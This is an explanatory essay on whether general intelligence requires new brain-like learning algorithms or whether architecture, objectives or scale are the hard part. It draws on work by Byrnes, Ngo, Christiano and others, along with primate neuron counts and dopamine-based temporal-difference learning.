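# Does general intelligence need brain-like learning algorithms, or is architecture the hard part?

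## What does it mean to ask whether learning algorithms or architecture are the hard part?

A learning system is a living or artificial system whose behaviour changes with experience. Examples include the human brain and artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots and image recognisers. The first designers of these networks borrowed ideas from the brain. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, a small network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Research on machines and research on brains have since become more separate. Large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, use a design that draws little on neuroscience.

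Brains are the only systems known to have reached general intelligence without a designer, so researchers keep studying them to find out what machines lack. A 2018 post, *Brains and backprop*, called this "the secret sauce question" and offered two possible answers. Human-level AI is either a conceptual problem that requires entirely new learning algorithms, or an engineering problem that requires much better versions of existing algorithms and hardware.

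A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the strengths of a system's connections in response to experience. How well the system learns also depends on its architecture, which determines what connections there are to adjust. The choice between algorithms and architecture leaves out two other factors, the objective the system is trained on and the experience it gets.

### Four ingredients of a learning system

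Suppose a network of artificial neurons has to tell circles from squares in pictures of ten by ten pixels. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the adjustable strength of that input's connection), adds up the results and turns the total into an output through a simple fixed formula. The 100 pixel values feed 20 neurons, and those 20 feed one more, whose output should be close to 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. The weights start at random values. *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* notes that artificial neural networks have no specific function at first and acquire one only as their weights change.

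This layout of parts and the 2,020 connections between them is the network's architecture, and it is fixed before learning starts. A designer could have chosen a convolutional network, which slides one small detector across the whole picture, so that what it learns about a square's corner in one place applies everywhere. The plain network has to learn about corners separately in each position. Engineers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well.

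The learning algorithm decides how the 2,020 weights change. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) begins with the crudest procedure, called "twiddling". It nudges one weight, keeps that direction if the error falls and tries the opposite direction if it doesn't, then moves on to the next weight. Twiddling works, but the shape network would need about 2,000 trials to adjust every weight once, and large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute those directions, finds all of them together by passing the error backwards through the network. The underlying problem of working out which of many connections should change, and in which direction, is called credit assignment.

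The objective, also called a loss, cost or reward function, is the quantity that learning increases or decreases. For the shape network, it is the gap between the output and the right answer. If the designer changes the right answers so that 1 stands for "large" and 0 for "small", the same network with the same algorithm and the same pictures will learn to judge size. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *Response to Blake Richards* that the game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess under one reward function and would learn suicide chess, where the aim is to lose, under another.

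The last ingredient is experience, which in the example is the collection of pictures. Suppose every circle in the collection is large and every square is small. The network can then reach a perfect score by measuring size, but it will get small circles wrong, even though nothing is wrong with its architecture, algorithm or objective.

So far a teacher has supplied the right answer for each picture. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward for what it did. With two possible shapes, a missing reward reveals the right answer. With ten, it reveals only that the network's answer, say "hexagon", was wrong. The problem is harder still for animals and game-playing programs, because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Reinforcement learning is a kind of problem that quite different algorithms address, so saying that brains use it doesn't specify which algorithm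 they use.

Authors divide these ingredients slightly differently. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now heads the research organisation Convergent Research, counts three in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*: architectures, learning rules and training signals. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) lists the same three plus training data, which matters a great deal when comparing a child with a machine that has processed much of the internet. Marblestone has also listed the starting weights separately. They fit most naturally with the architecture, since both exist before learning begins, and in an animal both may come from the genes.

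### Two meanings of "architecture"

"Architecture" can refer to the dimensions of a single network, such as the number and width of its layers. It can also refer to the division of a whole system into parts with different jobs. A common division has a world model that predicts the next sensory input, a value estimator that predicts how much reward will follow, and an action selector that chooses what to do.

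Byrnes ran into this ambiguity in the discussion under his reply to Richards, where a commenter claimed that architecture matters much more than the objective in determining whether an AI system is dangerous. Byrnes answered that he did not care at all about architecture in the sense of 96 layers versus 112. He considered it very important in the sense of having a world model alongside the parts that estimate value and choose actions, but said that architecture in this sense was not separate from the objective. The world model learns from errors in its sensory predictions and the value estimator from errors in its reward predictions, so choosing that division also means choosing several objectives.

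Some of the disagreement about brains comes from this double meaning of "architecture". In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field has neglected the very specific objectives that evolution may have built. Patel, summarizing the episode, places the brain's secret in its reward functions rather than its architecture. Yet Marblestone's account depends on dividing the brain into one subsystem that learns and another, mostly hardwired, that supplies the training signals, which is a claim about architecture in the larger sense of the word.

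### A working meaning of general intelligence

Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and the Mila institute, dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence". His objection starts from the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all tasks. If "general" means good at anything, such a system cannot exist. Richards grants that the theorem covers every possible task, including ones nobody cares about, and that humans prove human-level generality is possible. He still doubts that a single system will ever do all of the following: predict protein folding, manage traffic, devise new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit.

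Byrnes replies that "general" should mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal". He also tests for the ability to work out how to get a task done, rather than the ability to do it directly. A competent person who doesn't know how to predict a protein's folding looks for a program that does it, or studies the field and tries to write one. Working out what kind of system would fold proteins takes much of the same expertise as working out what kind would direct traffic, even though the two tasks themselves share almost none.

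General intelligence is the ability to take on roughly the range of problems that people can, including unfamiliar ones, by acquiring the knowledge and building the tools each problem requires. It has no sharp threshold. Byrnes sets a high bar in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), with the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human intervention. The definition used here is based on results, because one that required a system to keep changing its own connections while in use would rule out most present LLMs, whose weights stay fixed after training, regardless of what they can do.

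### What brains can and cannot prove

A brain-like learning algorithm would be necessary if no system could reach general intelligence without it. It would be sufficient if a system that used it could reach general intelligence with ordinary versions of the other components. The human brain shows that all its components together are sufficient, but not which of them general intelligence depends on. A single machine that reached general intelligence without a brain-like learning algorithm would refute the claim that one is necessary.

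Which route people will take is a separate question that depends on money, available hardware and what is easiest to try next. Byrnes separates "technically possible" from "will humans actually create them", though he thinks the answer to both is very probably yes. The brain's algorithm could be sufficient for general intelligence and better than the alternatives, yet go unused because something cruder arrived first. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of the field, takes seriously the possibility that LLMs will be that cruder system.

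"Brain-like" is also unclear without a level of comparison. A machine can resemble a brain in its individual neurons, its learning rule (how one connection changes, given the signals available to it), its circuits or its objectives, and it can do so at one of these levels while differing at all the others.

For comparisons with evolution, *Brains and backprop* distinguishes between biologically actual, plausible and possible algorithms. An actual algorithm is one that brains use. A plausible algorithm is one that brains might have used, given evolutionary pressures such as the need to save energy. A possible algorithm is any that a collection of cells could carry out, whether or not evolution could have reached it. For humans, legs are actual, and wings or fins are plausible because other animals have them. Wheels may be possible for an organism, but it is hard to see how they would evolve.

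The post applies this to backpropagation. If brains use it, engineers and evolution have converged on one solution, and brains probably have no special learning method that machines lack. If brains could plausibly have used it but do something else, their method is probably better, and machines lack it. If evolution could never have reached backpropagation, its absence from brains is little evidence of whether it is better or worse than what evolution found.

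The middle inference is the weak one because it assumes that the best plausible solution would have evolved, which is not guaranteed. One commenter on the post also observed that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate gradients, so the question is whether brains do gradient descent by any method. Another pointed out that convolutional networks and capsule networks, a rival design intended to represent objects in three dimensions, both learn by backpropagation. Proof that brains use backpropagation would therefore not help us choose an architecture.

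### The four answers

The first answer is that general intelligence needs a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and takes the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as proof that it exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar design, and dozens of theories about what its layers do contradict one another. Byrnes expects a machine built on the same principles to take a thousand times less computation to train than the LLMs of 2022. He also believes that LLMs will never reach general intelligence, but he doesn't argue for this in that essay. The argument from the cortex also has a gap, because a circuit we don't understand could still use a familiar learning principle in an unfamiliar arrangement.

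The second answer, which starts from that gap, is that known learning algorithms are enough once they have the right architecture. Yann LeCun is pursuing one engineering version of this answer by trying to build systems around a learned world model, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion for the work.

The third answer is that the hard part is the objectives that evolution built into the brain. Marblestone holds that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but still train models on mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. He draws heavily on Byrnes but gives objectives a larger role. Byrnes thinks that anyone who understood the brain's learning algorithms and the associated architecture could build a human-level system, and that the objectives would determine what it wanted. Marblestone suspects that the objectives also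 explain how people learn so much from so little.

The fourth answer is that a generic design suffices if it is large enough and has enough data. Its supporters usually cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that simple general methods with massive computing power beat hand-crafted ones. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) adds that LLMs still seem to get better results with scale, and that any new approach would quickly receive the same computing power. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, Transformer reports.

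| Answer | A finding in its favour | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| An undiscovered algorithm | The cortex follows a learning rule unlike any in use, and machines that adopt it need far less experience | A machine reaches general intelligence by known methods |
| Known algorithms, right architecture | Rearranging a system's parts, with the learning algorithm unchanged, supplies missing abilities | Very different arrangements all fail at the same things |
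| Evolved objectives | Richer objectives let the same network learn the same skills from much less experience | A system with one simple objective learns as broadly and as quickly as a person |
| Scale with a generic design | Larger versions of one design keep closing the gaps | Gains stop while people can still do things that the networks cannot |

Few real comparisons are this clean, because one ingredient can make up for another. If the plain shape network gets enough pictures with circles in every position, it will learn to recognise them everywhere, as the convolutional network does from fewer. Driving presents the same problem on a larger scale. Transformer's writer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours at the wheel, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. A better learning algorithm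 would explain the difference, but so would a better division of the brain into parts or an inherited interest in the things that matter on a road. A defender of scale can reply that a teenager brings some sixteen years of seeing and moving to the first lesson, so 50 hours is the wrong figure to compare.

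## Why might general intelligence need no new principles?

Two of the four answers imply that machines can reach general intelligence without anyone first discovering a new principle of learning: known algorithms with the right architecture, and scale with a generic design. The argument from the brain for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains learn by principles that resemble ones engineers already know.
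3. Human brains differ from less capable learners in the arrangement of their parts and in their size.
4. Engineers therefore need to tune and enlarge existing systems, and have nothing fundamental left to discover.

The conclusion follows only if a good enough arrangement is easy to find, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption. An arrangement can be as hard to find as an algorithm, and if nobody has yet thought of the brain's arrangement, finding it would be a discovery too.

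### How much of human generality belongs to the brain?

People have general intelligence by definition, but it is less clear how much of it is due to the brain. Byrnes points out that a single, unmodified brain design produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. But nobody produced these alone, and Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites Joseph Henrich's view that people are distinctive because they learn from one another accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations.

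Henrich's view supports the case that general intelligence needs no new principles, because engineers can already give a machine much of humanity's accumulated knowledge as text. But that knowledge can't fully explain human abilities, since an ape raised in a human household doesn't learn algebra.

### The secret sauce question

The premise that brains learn in familiar ways has some support. Cells that release the chemical dopamine, for instance, behave much like an error signal that reinforcement learning already uses. *Brains and backprop* proposed a more decisive test, which was to find out whether the human brain learns by backpropagation. The post connected each possible finding to how near human-level AI is:

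| Finding about backpropagation | Implication for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Brains use it | Near, and there is probably no secret sauce |
| Brains could plausibly have evolved it, but do something else | Far off, and there probably is a secret sauce |
| Cells could carry it out, but evolution could not plausibly have reached it | Unclear, and there may be several secret sauces |
| No collection of cells could carry it out | Unclear, for the same reason |

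The prediction of a long wait is based on how well brains perform. In 2018, brains still beat deep learning (training networks with many layers) at many tasks, while using about as much energy as a laptop and learning from far fewer examples than they have connections.

The prediction of a short wait is harder to defend, because it assumes that the learning algorithm was the only thing missing. One commenter thought it most likely that several key mechanisms were needed, such as long-term memory. A network might need to freeze some weights or add neurons as it learns, and engineers wouldn't learn how to do either from finding out that brains use backpropagation.

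Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected more broadly in the same discussion that the post put too much emphasis on learning algorithms and too little on representations, the form in which a system holds its knowledge. His main example was the "poverty of the stimulus" argument in linguistics, which holds that children hear too few sentences to work out grammar from scratch, so they must rely mostly on inherited instincts to narrow down what the sentences mean. Even if children did use backpropagation when they heard a new sentence, we would learn little about those instincts from that fact, because backpropagation can train many different kinds of system. Ngo expected that AI would need at least one theoretical breakthrough in representation, whatever the brain's learning rule turned out to be.

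LLMs have since weakened the example, since they learn grammar without any built-in grammatical rules. But they need vastly more text than a child hears, so the child's efficiency still needs explaining. Byrnes adds the case of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having a grammatical language to copy. An LLM trained without any grammatical language would not start to produce it. The children had something that current machines lack, which could be inherited grammar, as Ngo's argument suggests, or a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes.

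### A primate brain with more neurons

Herculano-Houzel (2012) argues in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* that the human brain is built like other primate brains and simply has more neurons. Neuroscientists had long thought it exceptional, with a cortex too large for an animal of our size. She and her colleagues count neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei that carry a chemical marker for neurons.

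The table below gives estimates for four species. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the whole-brain figures for people and apes and the cortical figure for the elephant. The other cortical figures are Herculano-Houzel's, from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The elephant's whole-brain figure comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

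| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about two and a half times as many in the cortex. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. If neuron counts explain human intelligence, the neurons that matter are probably those in the cortex.

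These counts are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. People within each study also differed by 100% or more, and the lowest count was 7.2 billion, barely above the chimpanzee figure. The studies used different methods, so a direct comparison is risky. But if some people with ordinary abilities do have so few cortical neurons, neuron count alone cannot explain the difference between human and chimpanzee abilities.

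Researchers also disagree about how much evolution rearranged the brain as it grew. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's old figures, in which the prefrontal cortex, the area most involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel's team instead found that the prefrontal region took up the same relative volume, and held the same proportion of neurons, in people and other primates. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports Holloway's view that reorganisation mattered at least as much as growth. This matters to engineers because they already know how to make a network bigger but would have to work out what any rearrangement was for.

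In *How hard is implementing intelligence?* (2018), Ngo notes that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived only about 6 million years ago, which left evolution little time to redesign the brain. He suggests that the step from ape to human intelligence may have needed few changes, or that evolution may have moved unusually fast because tools and coordinated hunting supported larger populations and individuals competed to outsmart their rivals. Genetic evidence gives some support to the first explanation. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain is large mainly because it keeps growing at the fetal rate into early infancy, and this came from changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. However, the neocortex grew more than other parts of the brain.

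### Was the primate design easy to find?

If a human brain is a chimpanzee brain with more neurons, an engineer who had a working chimpanzee brain would only need to enlarge it. But nobody has built a chimpanzee brain, so unless the primate design was itself easy to find, the evidence does not support the view that general intelligence needs no new principles.

Human intelligence may have needed no principles beyond those already at work in other mammals' brains. Ngo observes that most mammals seem to see the world as objects with distinct properties, and he wouldn't be surprised if building an ape-level version of that understanding were the hardest part of making a generally intelligent machine. Abstract reasoning might then be a simple extension. The parts of the brain that humans share with other mammals also took far longer to evolve than the human additions. Almost all the structures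 and cell types in a mouse's brain are also present in a primate's, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review.

Intelligence may be very hard to evolve, even though evolution produced it without foresight. Ngo explains that only intelligent creatures ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. The same selection effect can make individual steps look easier than they are. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth's formation. But suppose that life took 100 billion years to appear on an average Earth-like planet, and that such planets stayed habitable for only 6 billion. Intelligent creatures would still find that life had appeared early on their own planet, because planets where it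 appeared late would have become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved.

Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence. Octopuses use tools, crows deceive one another and dolphins communicate in sophisticated ways, although the last ancestor people share with octopuses was something like a worm. This makes it less likely that clever behaviour depended on one lucky accident. Ngo adds that brains work even though their signals depend on drifting chemicals, and that they can sometimes reorganise after damage. An algorithm that tolerates so much disturbance probably doesn't need very precise tuning. But nobody knows whether an octopus's way of solving problems could ever grow into general intelligence, and a robust algorithm can still be hard to discover.

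### One general learner or many specialists?

The design would be easier to find if it contained very little. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2015 that the brain is a "universal learning machine". Such a machine starts with three things:

- a prior, meaning a set of initial preferences among the programs it might learn, which corresponds roughly to architecture;
- a basic utility function, which corresponds to the objective;
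- a general learning algorithm.

On this view, people inherit the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. They learn nearly everything else from experience, including all their significant mental skills and how to combine the skills they already have.

Cannell thinks the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make this combining possible by controlling which parts of the cortex send information to which others. In his simplified model, 100 cortical modules have 100 × 100 possible connections, so the basal ganglia operate 10,000 switches. By learning which switches to turn on and when, the brain can assemble the same modules into a procedure for counting objects or one for comparing sounds, without evolution having to design either.

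His best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2000 in which researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region came to process vision, though less well than the normal visual region does. Critics replied that each skill sits in much the same place in everyone's brain and that damage to one area can permanently remove one ability. Cannell answered that regions may specialise according to which inputs lie closest, and that damage to a learned program would cause the same losses as damage to an inherited one.

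*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* develops the opposing view. General intelligence would be compact if one efficient method worked across the problems that matter in the real world. The essay leans towards an ensemble, in which a general mind connects many narrow problem-solvers and produces new ones as needed. For example, people with damage to one brain region can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognising other objects, and in a few rare cases the reverse happens. At six months, babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

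These findings don't rule out a general learner. If recognising faces were a learned skill, a baby who sees human faces every day and almost never sees monkey faces would get better at recognising human faces. A general method can produce a specialised result, just as the same training procedure can produce one network that recognises faces and another that plays chess. A different weakness of Cannell's theory is that universality doesn't explain how brains learn fast enough to be useful, which is the hard part. A "universal" machine could eventually learn almost anything, but random search also finds the right answer eventually.

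Bakshi, a lawyer, argues that no single advance will be enough. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, he lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and groups them into eight clusters. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's symbols connect to things in the world as well as to other symbols. In his view, no constraint reduces to another, so progress on one doesn't bring progress on the rest, and larger models alone won't meet them all.

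The list is a useful checklist, but the conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Bakshi examines only six of the constraints in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates. He also acknowledges that he has only one example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to separate what any general mind needs from what people happen to have. More importantly, two abilities can need separate explanations and still come from the same source. For example, a child's brain learns to see and later learns to keep promises, even though nobody can restate contract law in terms of neuroscience.

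### Prosaic AGI and the students of 1990

The history of machine learning offers an argument that doesn't depend on brains. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems act as people intend, introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for a general system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave this a probability of more than 10%, which he thought high enough to justify preparing for it. He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down how a general machine might work, could easily have given the same group of methods a probability of 10–20%.

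Christiano later made the historical claim more precise in the discussion under *Brains and backprop*. A commenter remembered him saying that superintelligent AI was plausibly zero or one major theoretical insights away, and that the field hadn't had such an insight since the 1980s. Christiano restated this as a thought experiment in which about 20 good graduate students from 1990 get a large budget and the computers, software tools, data and all other technology of 2017 except the AI. He thought it plausible that they could come close to the best results of 2017 in three years, both in supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached) and in reinforcement learning. He thought they would more likely than not succeed if they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, 36 in all, such as whether to explore a particular approach.

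He didn't expect them to rediscover everything. Sixty person-years would leave little time for any one application, so they would probably finish a few years behind the leaders. He chose 1990 because neural networks trained by backpropagation were already a prominent idea, and he was less confident about students from the 1970s.

If Christiano is right, most of the progress between 1990 and 2017 came from better hardware, more data and many modest ideas. Nobody can run the experiment, and some of its rules are unclear. For example, a software library for training neural networks contains a lot of knowledge about how to train them, so giving it to the students would settle part of the question in advance. The larger problem is that the systems of 2017 were nowhere near general, so a group could reproduce the progress from 1990 to 2017 without a major insight and still need one to go further.

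The post reports that Christiano's explanation moved its writer towards the view that intelligence depends on getting many small things right rather than one big thing. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing remains to be discovered. A field can hire more people to look for many small insights and expect fairly steady progress, whereas one large insight could arrive next year or take fifty years.

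Researchers also have trouble telling tuning from discovery while the work is going on. According to the post, the right algorithm with slightly wrong settings may not work at all, and a single test can take years of computing time on one graphics processor. When a test fails, they often can't tell whether they had a bad idea or a good one with bad settings.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Byrnes accepts that much of the brain learns by methods AI researchers already know, such as supervised learning and a standard form of reinforcement learning, but he thinks the cortex has a core that is still undiscovered. He relies on some of the same facts as the people who expect no new principles. The human genome is small and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so whatever makes people intelligent can't be very complicated. The primate evidence fits both views, because it suggests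 that something in the primate cortex works much better when there is more of it but doesn't show whether engineers already have that thing.

One objection is that, with companies spending so much on AI, somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. Even a simple idea can take a long time to find, as when statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework.

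His theory also leads him to expect that once a machine of the new kind does anything impressive, it will need somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train it from scratch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing one still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM. In his view, early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably work badly, perhaps using a thousand times more computation than a human brain to reach the same level. He expects developers to combine these early versions with LLMs to get useful results sooner, so the improvement would be gradual.

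Byrnes had compared his future machine to AlphaZero, which took little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. In reply, Greenblatt used figures from AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, to estimate that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best players would take 30 to 300 times more computation. He added that the best Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

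Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate improvements, perhaps 20. Engineers who found half of them should already have something that partly works. A third commenter disagreed, because engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. The steam engine developed through a series of cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

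Greenblatt's replies weaken Byrnes's timetable more than his claim that something is missing, because progress could be gradual and still require 20 discoveries. Greenblatt also says that his expectation of slower progress doesn't depend much on LLMs reaching superintelligence. Neither he nor Byrnes settles whether the cortex does anything that a known algorithm in a better arrangement could not.

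### How long would a new paradigm take?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if LLMs will never be enough, general intelligence need not be far off, because the missing idea may be a short step from present methods. He treats AI systems as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of LLMs and the first general machine will be. He says that machine will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. LeCun, for example, rejects LLMs but still thinks the first general systems may come from deep learning.

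Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time can expect to last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size happened T years ago, one simple version of the law puts the chance of still waiting after t more years at T/(T + t). The chance falls to one half when t equals T, and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within T/3 years. Alexander dates the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. This gives:

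| Size of the breakthrough needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures, and the last column uses the same formula. He sees the law as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI systems will increasingly help them.

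This is a good reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence is a remote concern because it needs a new paradigm, but it is much weaker as a forecast. The next breakthrough as big as the transformer might solve some other problem and not provide the idea that general intelligence needs. The result also depends on which past breakthrough the formula counts from. Alexander's own list includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, which he dates to 1967. If general intelligence needs an idea that basic, the same formula gives a 25% chance of finding it within about 20 years and an even chance within 59.

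## Do animals learn by reinforcement learning?

Animals repeat actions that brought them food and stop those that didn't, so they clearly solve the kind of problem that reinforcement learning describes. It is less clear which algorithm they use. The usual answer is temporal-difference learning, a method that engineers also use, and most of the evidence for it comes from brain cells that release dopamine. These cells provide the strongest evidence from any part of the brain that brains learn by principles we already know. Since 2022, however, several laboratories have argued that dopamine has a different role.

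### How temporal-difference learning works

The algorithm keeps an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each situation, or state. This estimate is the state's value, written V. Whenever the animal moves from one state to the next, the algorithm compares the old estimate with the new information:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received during the move, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes V(now) by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate.

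Suppose a drop of juice always follows a tone after a short delay. The two states are the cue and the delay, and the juice is a reward of 1. Both values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and gamma is 1. On the first trial, the move from cue to delay produces no error because both values are still 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(delay) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(cue) rises to 0.25.

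| Trial | Error on moving from cue to delay | Error at the reward | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The cue gains value even though no juice arrives during it. The algorithm uses the value of the delay in place of the reward, so it can assign credit to events well before the reward arrives. An older psychological model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 also learns from surprise but doesn't represent the delay between a cue and its outcome.

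With more training, both values approach 1 and the error at the juice approaches 0. The animal still can't predict when the tone will sound, so the state before the tone has a value near 0 and the tone produces an error of about 1. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. A brain that used this algorithm should therefore contain a signal that rises at the tone, stays flat when the expected juice arrives and falls when the juice is missing.

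### The dopamine signal in monkeys and rats

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaque monkeys behave this way, firing more at unexpected rewards and at cues that predict reward, not changing at fully expected rewards, and firing less when an expected reward fails to come. In those experiments, 55 to 80% of the neurons followed this pattern, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review. Later work made the match more exact. In a task with several steps, monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the rise and fall of the calculated error, according to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013).

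The algorithm has roots in animal psychology, so its resemblance to animal behaviour is no great coincidence. According to the 2026 review, psychologists' experiments led to the first learning rules based on prediction errors, which computer scientists refined before neuroscientists took them up. The algorithm's match with individual neurons is more impressive, because the psychologists based their rules on behaviour, not on dopamine recordings.

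But the recordings couldn't show that dopamine causes learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats by making dopamine neurons fire at chosen moments. The researchers used a virus to give these neurons a light-sensitive protein, then triggered them with light through an optical fibre in the brain.

The experiment relied on an effect called blocking. Rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port. The experimenters then presented the sound and a visual cue together, followed by the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the visual cue, because the sound already predicts the reward and so the reward produces no prediction error. If dopamine acts as the error signal, a burst of it at the moment of reward should make the rats learn about the visual cue.

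When Steinberg and colleagues later presented the visual cue alone, rats that had received the bursts with their reward spent more time in the port on the first trial than either control group. One group had received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the other had the protein but received the light between trials. Across all three test trials, the overall difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

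The experiment also tests two other explanations. Dopamine affects how strongly animals act on values they have already learned, and *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) discusses both this role and its role in learning. But the rats received no stimulation during the test, so a temporary boost to motivation can't explain what they did. The stimulation might also have made the sugar water more attractive. To check this, Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats' preference didn't change.

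In a second test, the experimenters replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue. Rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water kept responding, and they still went to the port faster than the controls the next day, when they received no stimulation. Chang, Gardner and colleagues instead blocked brief rises in dopamine and found that this prevented rats from learning about unexpected rewards.

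### Actor and critic

An animal that knows how valuable a state is still has to learn what to do in it. In an actor-critic algorithm, a critic learns the values and an actor learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state). The same error trains both. If a rat presses a lever and things turn out better than expected, the critic raises the value of the state the rat was in, and the actor becomes more likely to press the lever in that state again.

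Many neuroscientists see this actor-critic arrangement in the basal ganglia. Their main input region is the striatum, where dopamine changes the strength of connections from the cortex. In the usual account, the lower (ventral) striatum is the critic, the upper (dorsal) striatum is the actor, and dopamine neurons send the error to both. On that account, the basal ganglia are an architecture in the larger sense, and a known algorithm trains them.

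*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) offers evidence for the critic's half of the circuit. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum, dopamine release strengthened one class of neurons' responses to stimuli that had come just before it. Those neurons drove the dopamine neurons, and their effect closely matched γV(now) − V(a moment ago), the error formula without the reward.

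The most informative result came from long, steady stimulation, during which the dopamine response settled at a negative level. Stronger stimulation made it more negative. If the circuit simply measured how fast the value was changing, a constant value would produce no response. The temporal-difference formula instead gives γV − V, which is slightly negative when γ is below 1. For example, it gives −0.1 when γ is 0.9 and V is 1.

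### Beyond a single error about average reward

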